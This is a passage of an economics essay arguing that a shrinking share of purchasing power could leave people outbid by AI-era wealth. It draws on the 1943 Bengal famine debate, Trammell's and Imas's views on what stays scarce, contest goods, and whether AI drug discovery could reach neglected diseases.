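The best-known case of people losing food to buyers with more money is the Bengal famine of 1943, in which two to three million people died. The economist Amartya Sen estimated in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 percent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

Sen called it a "boom famine" and argued that the change was in who could buy the food. Japan had taken neighbouring Burma, and Britain's military spending was pouring money into Calcutta and its industries. The price of rice in the city more than doubled between December 1942 and May 1943. The government and large employers bought rice for Calcutta's workers and sold it to them below the market price. In the countryside, farm labourers' cash wages rose far more slowly than the price of rice. A fisherman's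 catch or a craftsman's day of work also bought less and less food.

Sharecroppers were about as poor as farm labourers but fared better, because they received part of the harvest instead of cash. This is relevant to payments governments might make to people who lose their jobs to AI. If businesses with fast-growing revenue were bidding for the same land, people on a basic income fixed in dollars would be in the labourers' position. A basic income set as a percentage of output would protect them better.

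Historians dispute Sen's figures for the food supply. Peter Bowbrick argued in the 1980s that the crop statistics were too poor to support Sen's conclusion and that the shortage was much larger. Mark Tauger later pointed to a fungal disease that had ruined much of the rice at research stations in late 1942. A cyclone had also damaged the winter harvest, and imports from Burma had stopped. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda concluded that Bengal really was short of food, and that hoarding by merchants, which officials blamed at the time, explained little of the shortage. He mainly blamed the British authorities, who gave the war priority and did not send enough food to make up the deficit.

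If Ó Gráda is right, the province had too little rice, and a shrinking share of the money helped decide who went hungry. That is narrower evidence about share than Sen's account offers, and it comes from months in which almost nothing could increase the supply. In peacetime, high prices would probably have drawn in rice from elsewhere. A smaller share is therefore most dangerous for goods that stay scarce however long buyers wait, and when demand grows faster than anyone can add supply.

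### What would stay scarce?

Economists disagree about which goods those would be, and they usually treat it as a question about wages. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, who teaches at the University of Chicago and directs economic research on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, expects the scarce goods to be human company and attention. Imas starts from farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2 percent now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent more of their money on other things.

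He thinks the same will happen when AI makes most goods cheap. The money would go to what he calls the relational sector, meaning teachers, nurses, therapists, waiters and others whose presence is part of what the customer is buying. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, being the only copy raised the value people placed on an art print by 44 percent if it was human-made and 21 percent if it was made with AI.

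Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, gives the idea a mathematical form in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), and then argues against it. Suppose a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods, in quantity K, and human services, in quantity L, is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machine-made goods can give this person ten times as much satisfaction as human services can. But if K doubles from 3 to 6, the value of one more unit drops from about 0.5 to 0.025. The quantity has doubled and the price has fallen twentyfold, so the ratio of spending on machine-made goods to spending on human services falls to a tenth of what it was. If K keeps growing, nearly all spending eventually goes to human services.

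Trammell doubts this will happen, because other things besides human services would stay limited, including minerals, natural beaches, patented goods and inventions too new for mass production. Machines also keep supplying new things to want. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict the effects of automation. This person might have expected people to have all the horses and yogurt they could use, and nothing left to spend money on except singers. In fact, singers still get a negligible share of spending. Imas objected in the same interview that performers are the wrong comparison, since a doctor who explains a diagnosis is also selling human attention. He added that nobody has the data on demand that would settle the matter.

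For people whose share is falling, Patel's own question in that interview matters more. People may pay extra for a human barista, but machines won't. People also buy machine-made goods, so money keeps leaving the human economy, and little returns from selling human services. If AI systems held most of the wealth, the relational sector would keep people employing one another but do little to restore their share.

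Trammell also lists what he calls contest goods, such as legal services, marketing, cybersecurity and weapons, whose value to a buyer depends largely on how much the other side has bought. In the example, people start with 60 percent against everyone else's 40 and end with 3 percent against 97. Having five times as much money as before helps them little against an opponent with more than 30 times as much as they have. Trammell allows that extra spending may stop mattering in some contests, such as a lawsuit in which both sides already have good enough lawyers. But in a war, the side that spends the most might win almost every time.

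A small share would probably do the most harm here. Keeping the 300 would mean winning some of these contests, in courts, elections and legislatures, against organisations that wanted the money for something else.

### Food, homes, power, medicine and air

Most human needs depend on more than one kind of good. Growing food takes seeds and pest control, whose research costs would be easier to cover in a market five times the size, but it also takes fields, which are in fixed supply. Rich people are not much of a threat to the food supply because they can't eat much more than the poor do, but a buyer who wanted the fields for something else would threaten it.

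Housing is similar. Robots might build houses cheaply, but each house needs a plot. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, points out that most of the value of a typical American house comes from the building or from being near other people, with little from the land itself, and that the price of a median house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. He expects the very rich to compete for the most beautiful beaches rather than for ordinary homes around Kansas City, so r would be small. But he adds that land could become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world.

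Energy is the need that people and AI systems have most in common. Growing demand from data centres should fund better ways of generating electricity, but in the meantime data centres compete with households for the existing supply.

Medicines depend mainly on research costs, which human buyers or donors would have to cover, since AI systems don't fall ill.

Clean air doesn't fit any of these groups because people don't buy it directly. It depends on governments restraining polluters. A regulator who weighed costs and benefits in money would compare what residents would pay for cleaner air with the value of what the factories produce. If the first had risen about fivefold and the second a hundredfold, the regulator could decide against the residents even though nobody had outbid them in a market.

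### What neglected diseases are evidence of

Insurers and patients spent $1.2 billion in 2008 on Cerezyme, a drug for the rare enzyme disorder Gaucher disease. This was only about 0.002 percent of world output, but $1.2 billion a year was plenty to repay Genzyme's research, so the company made the drug. Sleeping sickness patients could not have repaid the research for their disease. Halving the incomes of Americans and Europeans would have raised these patients' share of the world's purchasing power, but they still could not have repaid it.

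Neglected diseases are therefore mainly evidence about the level of purchasing power, because the threshold a drug has to pass is an amount of money, whatever fraction of the world's wealth that is. Some findings are about its share, such as large companies' retreat from work on infections and the dip in some late-stage trials after Medicare began paying for more medicines. Both fit the ranking test, but there are few such findings, and most have other explanations.

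Sleeping sickness does not show that everyone whose share falls to 3 percent will be neglected. If people had five times today's money and research cost the same, a drug worth developing today would still be worth developing. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* jokes about well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear a permanent underclass. In the joke, their worst case is owning a terraformed moon, perhaps a slightly smaller one than somebody else's. The moon comes from an AI executive who has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, so even there people depend on a donor.

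The 300 is also a total, and many people might get very little of it. Trammell notes that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In the interview with Patel, he argued that modest savings would buy a lot if automation were quickly making most goods cheaper. He was less confident about poor countries, where people have less to begin with and their savings are less tied to the world economy.

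Automation could also keep poor countries from growing out of neglect. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. Trammell expects this catch-up to slow or stop once machines can replace workers, leaving countries' relative incomes roughly in line with the capital they started with. The world economy might then grow a hundredfold while a farmer in Congo has no more money for medicine than before. The problem would be the absolute amount the farmer can spend, as it is with neglected diseases.

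### Cheaper research

If research becomes cheap enough, a drug can become profitable to develop without anyone becoming richer. This is the best reason to doubt that AI would leave poor patients as neglected as they have been, since it might lower the cost of finding medicines even as it reduced people's share of wealth.

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, thinks AI could help raise the success rate of drug candidates from 8 to 16 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. That would halve the number of candidates a company has to test for each approval, and might nearly halve the cost. He also expects the time from a finished candidate to approval to fall from about twelve years to seven or eight. Most of the time saved would come from faster handling of information and operations, while tests in animals and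 people would take about as long as before.

The early results are encouraging but limited. About 175 programmes that began with AI have reached human trials, according to The Business Times' *AI for life science*. Between 80 and 90 percent of the AI-identified molecules pass the first phase, compared with a historical 52 percent, and about 40 percent pass the second, compared with 29 to 40 percent. Together, these rates mean that about one in three passes both phases, compared with one in five to one in seven conventional drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a higher second-phase rate of 45 percent for companies built around AI, but warns that the data are limited. These companies may also have started with diseases whose biology scientists already understood well.

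As of October 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval for any disease, neglected or otherwise, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, with an FDA decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is disputed, because its discoverers used physics simulations as well as machine learning. Another leading candidate, Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, is for a disease that scars the lungs. Both diseases have many patients in rich countries.

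Insilico's founder says AI, combined with China's research facilities, can cut the search for a drug candidate from about four and a half years to as little as nine months. But nobody has yet shown that AI lowers the cost of bringing a medicine to approval, according to City News Service's *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?* (2026).

AI has so far produced leads and tools for neglected diseases. In 2018 a British team reported that Eve, a robot that chooses and runs its own experiments, had helped show that triclosan, an ingredient of some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need. Turning a finding like that into a medicine would take many years and several trials. Nishan (2025) describes most uses of AI on these diseases as still at an early stage, and notes that good data are often sparse where the diseases are most common.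 A model has less to learn from when few hospitals keep records and few laboratories have studied the parasite.

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced its own programmes for diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, limited to the work that comes before human trials. It cited its mission and said that doing the research itself would help it build better models and tools. Neither reason depends on patients' purchasing power. The programmes are push funding from a company that expects to use what it learns elsewhere.

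The benefit of cheaper research depends on how far a disease is from the threshold. Sullivan's figure of 200 million people with scabies implies a large market even at very low prices. If one in ten of them paid $1 a year above production cost, ten years of sales would bring in $200 million. That is far below DiMasi's $2.56 billion but close to the top of DNDi's range for a new drug. Halving DNDi's costs could therefore make a scabies drug pay for itself.

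Even with AI, sales to patients would not cover the cost of developing a sleeping sickness drug. If AI had done all the work before acoziborole's later trials for free, those trials and registration would still have cost about €30 million. At €5 each, 600 patients a year would pay €30,000 over ten years, a thousandth of that cost.

Testing a drug in patients generally costs more than discovering it, as PYMNTS points out, and cheaper discovery could make trials more expensive. If AI produces many more candidates for every disease, their trials will compete for the same hospitals, nurses and volunteers, and companies will have to choose which to run first. They could then test ten obesity drugs before a promising compound for leishmaniasis. Trials for neglected diseases are also slow for reasons unrelated to chemistry. Finding enough patients for the acoziborole trial took almost two and a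 half years, and designing the drug faster would not have shortened that.
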